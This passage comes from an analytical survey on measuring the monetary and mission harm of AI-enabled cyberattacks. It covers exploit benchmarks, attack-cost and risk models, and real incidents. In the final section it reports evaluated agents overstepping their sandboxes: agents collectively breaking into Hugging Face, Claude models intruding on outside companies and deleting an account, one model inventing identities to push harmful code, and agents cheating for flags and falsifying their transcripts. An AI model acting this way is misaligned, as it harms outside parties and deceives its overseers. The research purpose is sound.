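These contracts were all known to be vulnerable, so the totals leave out the cost of searching. To include it, the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scan 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. A single pass by GPT-5 cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218.

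That profit shows that such an attack can pay for itself, but the margin was small. One of the flaws was worth about $2,500, so if GPT-5 had missed the other, the scan would have lost nearly $1,000. The researchers expect costs to fall as attackers learn to skip unpromising contracts and models use fewer tokens. They found that the number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models.

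The simulation also gave the agents more capital than most thieves have. Each started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, which on Ethereum was worth over a billion dollars throughout 2025. Real attackers can sometimes borrow large amounts for the length of a single transaction, but they need a lender with the coins and may have to pay fees.

### Larger totals in 2026

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated SCONE-bench with 12 smart contracts that thieves had exploited since January 2026. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 for $35 million in simulated revenue, about $15 million more than the next-best Anthropic model. Since Opus 4.5, the simulated revenue of Anthropic's best models has doubled about every 0.7 months.

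That rate would multiply revenue more than 100,000 times in a year, so it can't last long. It is also much faster than the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated for the length of tasks models can complete, because one newly solved contract can double a dollar total. Since Mythos Preview has solved every contract, a later model can earn more on this set only by taking more from each one.

In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample of 541 real thefts and gave agents 200 of them as attack tasks. They told the agents which part of the contract was vulnerable and what type of flaw it had. They report the dollar total and a score that compares the agent's profit on each contract with the real thief's. Each contract's score is capped at 100%, so a rich target counts no more than a poor one.

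| Agent | Average score | Simulated profit | Running cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | $57.4 million | $2.39 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | $25.3 million | $3.27 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | $45.5 million | $4.45 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 37.4% | $24.2 million | $3.51 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | $44.7 million | $0.37 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same score, but GPT-5.5 made more than twice as much money. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, scored slightly below Opus 4.6 but took nearly twice as much money at about a tenth of the cost. Running GPT-5.5 on all 200 contracts cost about $480. Comparing that cost with $57.4 million would greatly exaggerate an attacker's return, because somebody else had already found the flaws.

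*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) ran a stricter test, using 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, later than the release of any model tested. Five agents attacked a copy of each blockchain from just before the real theft. None made a profit in any of the 110 combinations of agent and theft, although the best agent in a separate detection test found 65% of the flaws. The agents got no hints and had to gather the blockchain data and prepare the necessary tokens themselves, while those in SCONE-bench received the contract's code and balances along with a very large starting sum. These differences probably explain some of the gap between the two benchmarks' results. The models were also older than Mythos Preview, so the result is weak evidence of what agents could steal by May.

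OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents the benchmark that Peng and colleagues re-evaluated. It contains 117 flaws, most of them from contests in which companies pay people to audit their code. Detection is scored partly by the rewards those auditors received, but attacks are reported as a success rate, which was 71.0% for the best agent. The attacks drain contracts on a simulated blockchain that lacks the balances and neighboring contracts of a real one, so there was no realistic loss to report.

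### A price, a possible theft and a loss

The dollar figures in these studies measure three different sums.

| Sum | What determines it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a bug | What a company pays the person who reports or fixes it | BountyBench; the audit rewards in EVMbench |
| Potential theft | What the target holds on the chosen day and how much of it the agent can take | SCONE-bench; CyberChainBench |
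| Realized loss | What the victim is still missing after any recovery, plus the cost of the response | Confirmed fraud in an economic assessment |

A bounty reflects the company's budget and how badly it wants reports. One of the flaws in BountyBench let a user delete another customer's project. The customer could lose nothing or months of work, depending on the project and the backups, but the bounty would be the same. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) criticizes BountyBench for assuming that bounties match both attackers' gains and victims' costs. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats total bounties as a measure of damage, but less so of the BountyBench researchers, who refused to assign dollar values to the exploit tasks for much the same reason.

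A company can even pay for a bug that no thief could use. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed EVMbench and found at least four flaws labeled high severity that attackers can't exploit in practice. An agent that reported one of them could get credit for an audit reward even though the flaw put no money at risk.

The two new flaws that Xiao and colleagues found show how much the amount that could be stolen can differ from the amount lost. A thief could have used the first to take about $2,500 when they tested it in October 2025, but nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available. Before anyone stole the money, an anonymous volunteer removed all of it and returned it to its owners, so nothing was lost. They couldn't find the developer of the contract with the second flaw, and four days later a thief used that flaw to take about $1,000.

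The thief's gain can also differ from the victims' loss. Molly White's *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects* describes a theft of tokens whose market price was considerably higher than the $2.25 million the attacker made from them. The attacker also created new tokens without permission. This earned very little but crashed the tokens' prices, so existing holders lost value that the attacker never received.

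SCONE-bench simulates part of the difficulty of turning stolen assets into money. An agent has to finish with more of the blockchain's main currency than it started with, so it must sell any other assets it steals on the copied exchanges, where a large sale pushes the price down. The simulation doesn't include other traders reacting, a company freezing the stolen funds, or the difficulty of converting millions in cryptocurrency into dollars without getting caught. Xiao and colleagues call the $4.6 million a lower bound on the economic harm these models could enable. The figure is better evidence of what the agents could take under favorable conditions than of the minimum harm, because the loss could be lower if funds are rescued or higher once victims' other costs are included.

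### One large contract

Potential thefts vary enormously in size. In CyberChainBench, the median theft is $49,000 and the mean is $2.1 million. The largest, at $513 million, is nearly half the total for more than 500 incidents.

Suppose a benchmark has 99 contracts holding $50,000 each and one holding $20 million, and an agent takes all the money in any contract it exploits.

| Model | Contracts solved | Success rate | Simulated theft |
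|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 small | 50% | $2.5 million |
| B | 50 small and the large one | 51% | $22.5 million |
| C | 99 small | 99% | $4.95 million |

Model B takes nine times as much as model A because it exploits one more contract, a large one. Model C can exploit almost every contract and still takes less than a quarter as much as B. If the large contract had an easy flaw, the dollar ranking would be a misleading measure of skill, but it would still correctly identify which model could have stolen the most from these 100 targets.

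Two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million in SCONE-bench. Xiao and colleagues found almost no relationship between the complexity of a contract's code and the amount a thief could take, which depended mainly on how much the contract held at the time. A rising dollar total may therefore reflect richer targets that year as well as better models.

The published margin of error comes from resampling the models' results, so it measures uncertainty in the trend across models, not how much the totals would change with a different set of contracts. With only 12 contracts in the 2026 version, replacing one could change the total a great deal. Evaluators could report the total with and without the largest contract, and give the success rate next to both.

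### What money adds and what it omits

On a blockchain, money lost is about as objective a measure as a captured flag, because a program can replay the attack and check the balance. In an ordinary business, auditors have to determine the loss, and two of them may disagree about whether an overpayment was fraud or a clerk's mistake.

Unlike impact levels, losses in dollars can be added together, provided nobody counts the same dollar twice. If the wholesaler loses $25,000 to fraud and spends $6,000 on overtime after a stoppage, it has lost $31,000. The company's board and insurer already work in dollars, so they can compare $31,000 with the price of better backups or a second signature on large payments. This is an advantage over flag counts and five-level scales.

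But many serious losses never appear in the victim's accounts. The drone unit loses no money if an intruder copies its classified video. When the wholesaler's parcels arrive late, its accounts show overtime and refunds, but not that the clinic's patients went without supplies. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, has halted health services and fuel pipelines, and that one campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in 2022. The ransom or the repair bill wouldn't show how long patients waited for care. An evaluator could price the delay, but would have to choose the price, so the figure would no longer be objective.

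The same paper cites the International Monetary Fund's finding that extreme cyber losses quadrupled in size between 2017 and 2024. Money is well suited to comparing losses across industries and years, which a count of flags or delayed flights could not support.

Stolen money counts as harm to property, the highest of the five levels of outcome, even when the theft has no effect on the mission. The wholesaler could lose $25,000 to a false invoice and still ship every parcel on time. But for a contract that exists to keep deposits safe, losing the deposits is the mission effect. DOT&E's planners seem to have seen the difference, because in their example schedule, testers are to give the attackers goals that affect the mission and not only fraud or data theft. In the theft White describes, almost $290,000 came from a contract that one of the companies used for payroll. The mission effect would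 be the number of employees paid late, which the dollar figure doesn't show.

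## Attack-chain costing and quantitative risk models

The dollar totals from smart contracts measure what an agent could take from a particular set of targets. They leave out how many criminals would run such an agent, how often they would try, and how much they would have stolen without it. Several research groups have tried to estimate these quantities from task scores and other evidence, without building a copy of an organization.

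### Adoption and impact

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (January 2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued for this kind of analysis, adding two groups of questions to a capability score. The first group is about adoption, including whether the model would make attacks cheaper, let attackers reach many more victims, enable less skilled people to carry out attacks, or help attackers get past defenses. The second is about impact, which depends on who the likely users are and what they want, whether the attack is new, and how many more people could carry it out.

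Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models write convincing phishing emails, so a capability test would suggest a serious danger. But the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a sudden drop that year, after a provider of free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, although they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

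Lukošiūtė and Swanda's case study looks at attackers who ask a chatbot for help. The researchers wrote 100 technical questions based on known attack techniques and phrased them to sound innocent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with at least 90% of the requests, and their answers were correct 55%, 52% and 33% of the time, respectively. The researchers rated the risk as only moderate. Attackers would learn known techniques somewhat faster, but they couldn't attack many more victims, and complete novices still couldn't carry out a whole attack.

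The rating is reasonable for those models, which are long out of date, but the framework doesn't determine it. The factors have no weights or scales, so a reader who cared more about faster learning could call the risk high based on the same scores. The framework is more useful as a checklist of what a score leaves out.

### Pricing an attack phase by phase

Cost is one of the easier factors to measure. At Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, proposed tracking it as economists track inflation, using a basket of typical attacks. They analyzed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types of attack:

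- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overloads a system
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page

The 12,000 records are attempts, so they are better evidence of what attackers want from AI than of what AI does for them.

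To find the expensive parts of an attack, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of 13 major attacks from 2010 onward, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated how many days each phase would take a typical Google specialist without AI, and added direct expenses such as hardware. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000.

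| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | Builds the malware or exploit | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to run it | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting presence | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Directs the malware remotely | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 17.6% |

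If a phase accounts for a share *w* of an attack's cost and AI cuts the cost of that phase by a fraction *r*, the total cost falls by *w* × *r*. Halving the cost of weaponization saves about 18%. Eliminating the cost of both installation and command-and-control saves less than 10%.

In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of Rodriguez and colleagues' 50 challenges. It did best at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate, compared with about 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers link operational security skills mainly to installation and command and control, the two phases with the smallest shares of attack cost.

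But the calculation assumes an attacker who could already do all the work and wants to do it for less. A criminal who can't write an exploit gains much more than an 18% saving from a model that can. Some of the averages also depend heavily on one case, SolarWinds. Without it, average spending on the final phase falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one of the 12 hard challenges in the original set. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), but it completed none of the 13 challenges in a harder second version. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the same internal alert levels in 2026, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* notes that Google released few details of its tests.

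Google uses the phase costs to interpret these scores. Its experts also estimate how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate, which supplies the missing *r*. But the headline result for Gemini 3 Pro is the number of challenges it solved, with no estimate of how much it lowers the cost of an attack.

### What one success costs

Evaluators don't need experts to find out what it costs to run a model, because they can read the amount off the bill. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* sets out the case for reporting cost per success, the measure used earlier for network takeovers:

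expected cost per success = *c* / *p*

Here *c* is the average cost of a run and *p* is the success rate. Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model.

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

Many criminals could afford $224 per success, even though only 1.7% of attempts succeed. The second challenge has a higher success rate but costs four times as much per success.

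The $224 is an average, so an attacker may have to pay more. It covers about 59 runs, and the chance that all 59 fail is 0.983^59, or 36%. An attacker who wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would need to budget about $670 for 175 runs.

Low success rates also make the estimate imprecise. If the 4.16% came from one success in 24 runs, which would give almost exactly that rate, its 95% interval would run from 0.7% to 20%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from about $200 to $5,400. If a model never succeeds, the formula can't be used to calculate an expected cost, so Irregular wants evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up. Failing after $10,000 of attempts is much better evidence of a limit than failing after $2.

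The measure suits criminals who attack many targets and can retry freely. It is less useful for a spy agency attacking one closely watched system, where the first failed attempt may alert the defenders and lead them to block the entry point. Active defenses on the test networks would also make more runs fail and raise the cost of each success.

### The risk equation

Cheap successes may lead criminals to attack more often, but an evaluator still needs to know how many criminals there are and how much damage they do. The usual way to combine these quantities is to multiply them:

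expected harm per year = *A* × *N* × *p* × *H*

*A* is the number of attackers, *N* is the number of attempts each makes per year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the average harm per success. This formula extends the earlier one for the wholesaler's expected loss to a population of attackers and victims.

The table applies it to an invented industry of medical suppliers that criminals attack with ransomware.

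| Input | Without AI | With AI | Change | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 | × 1.5 | 20% |
| Attempts per group | 50 | 150 | × 3 | 55% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 | 20% |
| Harm per success | $400,000 | $440,000 | × 1.1 | 5% |
| Expected harm per year | $8 million | $59.4 million | × 7.4 | 100% |

The inputs multiply, so the last column gives ratios of the logarithms of the changes. For attempts, the ratio is ln 3 / ln 7.425, or about 55%.

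In this example, the estimate depends heavily on the number of attempts. An evaluator who measured only the improvement in the chance of success would predict $12 million of harm a year, about a fifth of the full estimate. But the number of attempts is a guess, and if each group made 75 instead of 150, the expected harm would fall by half, to $29.7 million.

Unlike a test on a single network, the equation covers every supplier in the industry and gives the difference that AI makes, which is $51.4 million a year here. Its output also changes in proportion to its inputs, unlike that of the table top's five-by-five matrix.

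Harm can also be measured in units other than dollars, such as hours of lost dispatch. If every successful attack stops dispatch for three hours, the industry loses 60 hours a year without AI and 405 with it. Someone would still have to check whether three hours is right.

### A baseline from past attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the equation to nine kinds of attack, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. The research organization SaferAI led the project. The most detailed model covers ransomware attacks on small companies by ten criminal groups of about ten people each. Without AI, the researchers estimate

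10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The $0.8 million comes from surveys and reports on past incidents. It consists of about $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom, assuming 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. These figures are unstable even without any change in AI. In the survey behind the recovery estimate, the average cost across companies of all sizes fell by nearly half between 2024 and 2025. The survey asked companies about their most significant attack, which probably raises the average. The figures also exclude harm to anyone but the victim.

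Murray and colleagues checked the baseline against what criminals earn. Their numbers imply ransom income of about $210,000 a year per gang member. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they count in the trade earned that much, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. The similar totals make the baseline more believable, but they can't confirm the separate inputs, because half as many attempts with twice the success rate would produce the same income.

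To estimate the 6.4% chance of success, the researchers split the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods. They estimated the chance that each step would succeed if the one before it had, then multiplied the results. An expert who slightly overestimates the attacker's chance at every step can nearly triple the expected harm, because ten steps with a 76% chance each give 6.4% overall, while ten steps at 84% give 17.5%.

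### From benchmark scores to probabilities

For the AI-assisted case, the researchers needed to know how each input changes with a model's benchmark score. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI pilot, no existing cybersecurity benchmark connects its scores to concrete threats. So the researchers asked experts to make the connection.

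The researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and ordered the tasks in each by difficulty. For every input, the experts estimated its value if attackers had an AI that could solve all the tasks up to a given level of difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then discussed their answers together and estimated again. A computer drew values from these ranges many thousands of times, multiplying them each time, to produce a range for the total.

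Some of the links are weak. The researchers tied the size of the ransom to Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt the victim's files, but they acknowledge that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, although several of the attacks depend on it. Once a model solves every task in both benchmarks, a stronger model can't receive a higher estimate.

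Expert time was also scarce. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts' work covered only the small-company ransomware model, took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts.

With the AI systems of late 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, but that result deserves little trust. The simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. No single input drove the increases across the scenarios. Attempts per group, the main driver in the invented example above, was never the largest driver here, partly because the simulated experts thought more attacks would attract police attention.

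### How wide the estimates were

The table shows the simulated experts' ranges for ransomware against small companies, assuming that the criminals have late-2025 AI.

| Input | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.44% | 15.1% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $279,000 | $1.8 million | 7 |
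| Total harm per year | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |

The chance of success has the widest range of any input, as expected, because it is the product of many uncertain steps. For an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the model estimates total harm at $30 million to $2.9 billion a year. The two ranges overlap so much that the model is little help in estimating how much harm the extra capability would add.

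The human experts were even less certain. They disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of groups, and disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimate of how much AI multiplies total harm was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, which no human panel has estimated, the totals for those scenarios are too low.

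Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Nobody has yet compared the models' estimates with what happened later. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment* (2026), SaferAI calls validation against real incidents an essential step that it has not yet taken. Validation would be hard because victims often hide attacks and criminals rarely report their failures, so even the true number of attempts is unknown.

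### Multiplying the parts or asking for the total

Fabien, a commenter on SaferAI's post, questioned whether the multiplication helps at all. Criminals will launch many more attacks if attacks become very profitable, and companies will spend more on defense if they lose too much. SaferAI's models miss both reactions because they treat the inputs as independent and hold defenses constant. Fabien would show experts the new AI model and ask them directly how much damage to expect.

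SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may each be imagining a different attack. It accepts that the biggest drawback of its models for now is probably that they are static, because a single figure for attacks per group doesn't capture how behavior might change after the first attack. It wants to try both approaches. Fabien's objection is strongest for large changes in capability, when attackers and defenders have the most reason to change their behavior. But if two experts give totals of $50 million and $5 billion, nobody can tell from the totals whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the chance of success, so it's unclear what evidence might settle the disagreement.

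Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the nonprofit research organization GovAI, used both approaches in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They studied worms that destroy or lock up data as they spread from computer to computer. They replaced the benchmark score with a more concrete condition, in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers build, within three months, an exploit that takes over widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. This condition involves less guesswork than a Cybench score, but testing it would take months.

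Researchers surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. When the researchers multiplied the separate estimates, the condition added roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. When they asked for totals, the median estimate of damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The median chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

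Both methods therefore point to billions of dollars in extra damage, but they aren't independent, because the respondents had read an earlier version of the report. Each round also had only 17 to 21 respondents, and they had few past cases to draw on. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya at about $1 billion and $10 billion, and think that worst-case versions could have caused $100 billion in damage. WannaCry stopped after seven hours only because its code contained an accidental off switch.

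The survey was already becoming outdated when the report appeared. The median expert expected AI to meet the condition in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

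## AI agents inside real organizations' systems

Nobody has yet checked such forecasts against the losses from real intrusions, but AI agents have broken into several real organizations. In one case, spies used an AI model against targets they chose. In the others, agents under evaluation went beyond their tests and attacked outsiders. Most of the public accounts come from the companies that built or tested the models, and describe the agents' behavior in much more detail than the victims' losses.

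### Espionage against about 30 organizations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people picked the targets and approved the important steps. Claude also exaggerated its results, at times reporting passwords that didn't work.

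Anthropic closed the group's accounts and notified affected organizations, but didn't name them or publish their losses. The security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had released no hard technical data that others could use to investigate, so outsiders can't tell whether the spies took valuable secrets or files of little value. The victims may not know yet either. If the spies stole a chemical manufacturer's process, the loss may only appear years later, when a competitor starts selling the same product.

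### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit flawed software to retrieve a flag. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

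The agents ran commands on 41 production servers, by OpenAI's count, and had full control of at least one machine. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging.

The effect on customers was small by comparison. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no outage and no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets. The intruders had wide access but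 hardly interfered with Hugging Face's mission, if that mission is to store people's files and deliver them intact.

Recovery still took a lot of work. Staff responded around the clock, fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised users to replace theirs. But Hugging Face doesn't report the hours of work or the time to rebuild, which DOT&E's testers would have recorded under "restore".

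The effect was small partly because the agents were looking for information and had no use for an outage. Hugging Face concluded that they had come to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. A saboteur with the same access as the agents might have done far more damage, so this case is weak evidence of how harmful the next such break-in would be.

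OpenAI also acknowledges that agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. A benchmark is less useful once its test material is public, so the copying may have harmed the mission of the data's owners even though Hugging Face's service kept running.

### The interruption at OpenAI

OpenAI had longer interruptions to its own work than any Hugging Face has reported. Late on July 4, before the break-in, heavy activity by agents crashed the internal service that supplies them with software. OpenAI took the service offline the next day and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, so the evaluators who depended on the service lost two or three days of work.

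The response to the break-in took much longer. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26, five weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions "significant cost and delays to frontier research", but says the events did not affect customer data or the availability of OpenAI's products.

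The size of the mission effect therefore depends on which mission the evaluator considers. There was no effect on serving ChatGPT's users, but the effect on developing new models lasted more than a month, and most of it came from OpenAI's decision to stop and repair its defenses. Some of that delay might have happened anyway, because OpenAI was also tightening security for its more capable Astra model.

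### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents, the earliest from January 2026. In each, Claude had to capture a flag in a fictional scenario. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic described all four incidents and examined why the models behaved as they did in its September 2026 alignment assessment.

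The Claude Mythos 5 incident shows how far a small action can spread. The model put harmful code in a public software library, which removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to inspect it. Even so, one system leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. The model had no information about the company when it uploaded the code.

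Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account, stopping only when the company's backend no longer responded. Anthropic doesn't say why this happened or how long it lasted. If the agent crashed the backend, the company lost a function and perhaps its whole service, but customers may have noticed nothing if the backend only stopped responding to the agent.

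The other two models each took over a machine belonging to an outside organization. An internal research model downloaded files from one company and left behind a tool for controlling the machine remotely, then recognized that the company was real and stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to another organization's system, changed its settings and read one person's private information. It had tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to do so didn't work.

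Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three incidents it found. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had noticed the intrusion. This is mild evidence that nothing important to them stopped for long, but it is not evidence that they were unharmed, because copying data leaves the original in place. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had several hundred rows of production data exposed.

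In July, Anthropic said the Opus 4.7 incident had the most serious impact. By September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5, because of the lengths that model had gone to and because it had explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. The two judgments are compatible because Anthropic was judging consequences in July and behavior in September, and someone deciding whether to release a model needs to consider both.

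### The UK institute's near miss

The agents in AISI's July 2026 incident did less damage to outsiders, mainly because people stopped them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it on an isolated system. AISI found no real-world harm from the incident, but said that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

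Within about an hour of noticing the activity, AISI staff had ended every run of the evaluation, isolated the machines and shut off internal access to the most capable models.

AISI recorded 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were Mythos 5 runs, or 21% of that model's 43. Anthropic's first search found that Claude had broken into real systems in only 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs.

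These rates differ so much because they measure different things. Anthropic's first search covered runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, though it missed some. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. In the simulation, the only solution lay outside the permitted area, and an automated tester tried to provoke bad behavior. None of the three rates is a forecast for ordinary use. An evaluator who combined one of them with an estimate of harm would have to state the conditions under which that rate was measured.

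### How high each case reached

The table places the cases on the five levels of outcome, using only what the public accounts support.

| Case | Highest level with public support | Evidence needed to judge the mission effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | Access to systems and data | What the spies took and what it was worth to the victims |
| Hugging Face | Control of systems | Any hours of lost service; staff time spent on recovery; the effect on the data's owners |
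| OpenAI's own systems | Effect on the mission, if the mission is research | How much of the delay the incident caused |
| Mythos 5 and the security company | Access to a live database | The company's account of what the model read or changed |
| Opus 4.7 and the company it mistook for its target | Possibly an effect on a function | Why the backend stopped responding, and for how long |
| Internal research model | Control of a system | What the machine did for its owner |
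| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Control of a system | What the machine did for its owner |
| UK institute's incident | At most, access to an isolated system | The time that the maintainer and others lost |

No outside victim has published a measurement of how an intrusion affected its mission. This gap in the evidence doesn't show that the effects were zero, because companies have reasons to keep such losses private and several of the victims remain anonymous.

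The deleted account is hard to place in the table. Its owner may have lost years of messages, which would be a harm to a person, the highest of the five levels, but the company might not have noticed losing one user out of several hundred. A score based only on the company's mission would not count this harm, or the exposure of one person's private information in the Opus 4.6 incident.

### What the task scores had indicated

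Task scores gave some warning about the models' skill. By May 2026, Mythos Preview could take over AISI's range The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts, so it was unsurprising that a later model could break into a real company. The scores were less useful for judging which models could do harm, because a model that can't finish a 32-step attack may not need to if its target is poorly secured. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to finish that range in all ten attempts, yet an early version of it took control of a real organization's machine. Anthropic found that the models in the first three incidents had used only basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

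The scores also came from agents working alone. In the 2025 campaign, people made the important decisions, so a model that would have stalled on a cyber range could still be useful to a skilled team. At Hugging Face, the agents helped one another. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones they couldn't have reached separately, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A benchmark that averages the results of isolated runs doesn't measure what agents can do together.

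The scores from the tests in which the incidents happened were even less informative. Before the break-in, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident, so the agents that caused the incident were mostly stuck on these unsolved tasks. Most had already worked out the correct flag by cheating, but continued because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they got it. According to OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

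Anthropic reports no captured flag in any of its four incidents. An evaluator who looked only at the results would have recorded several failures and missed the break-ins. Agents' own records can also be misleading. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts to hide how they had worked. Investigators also needed the victim's logs to learn what had happened at Hugging Face.

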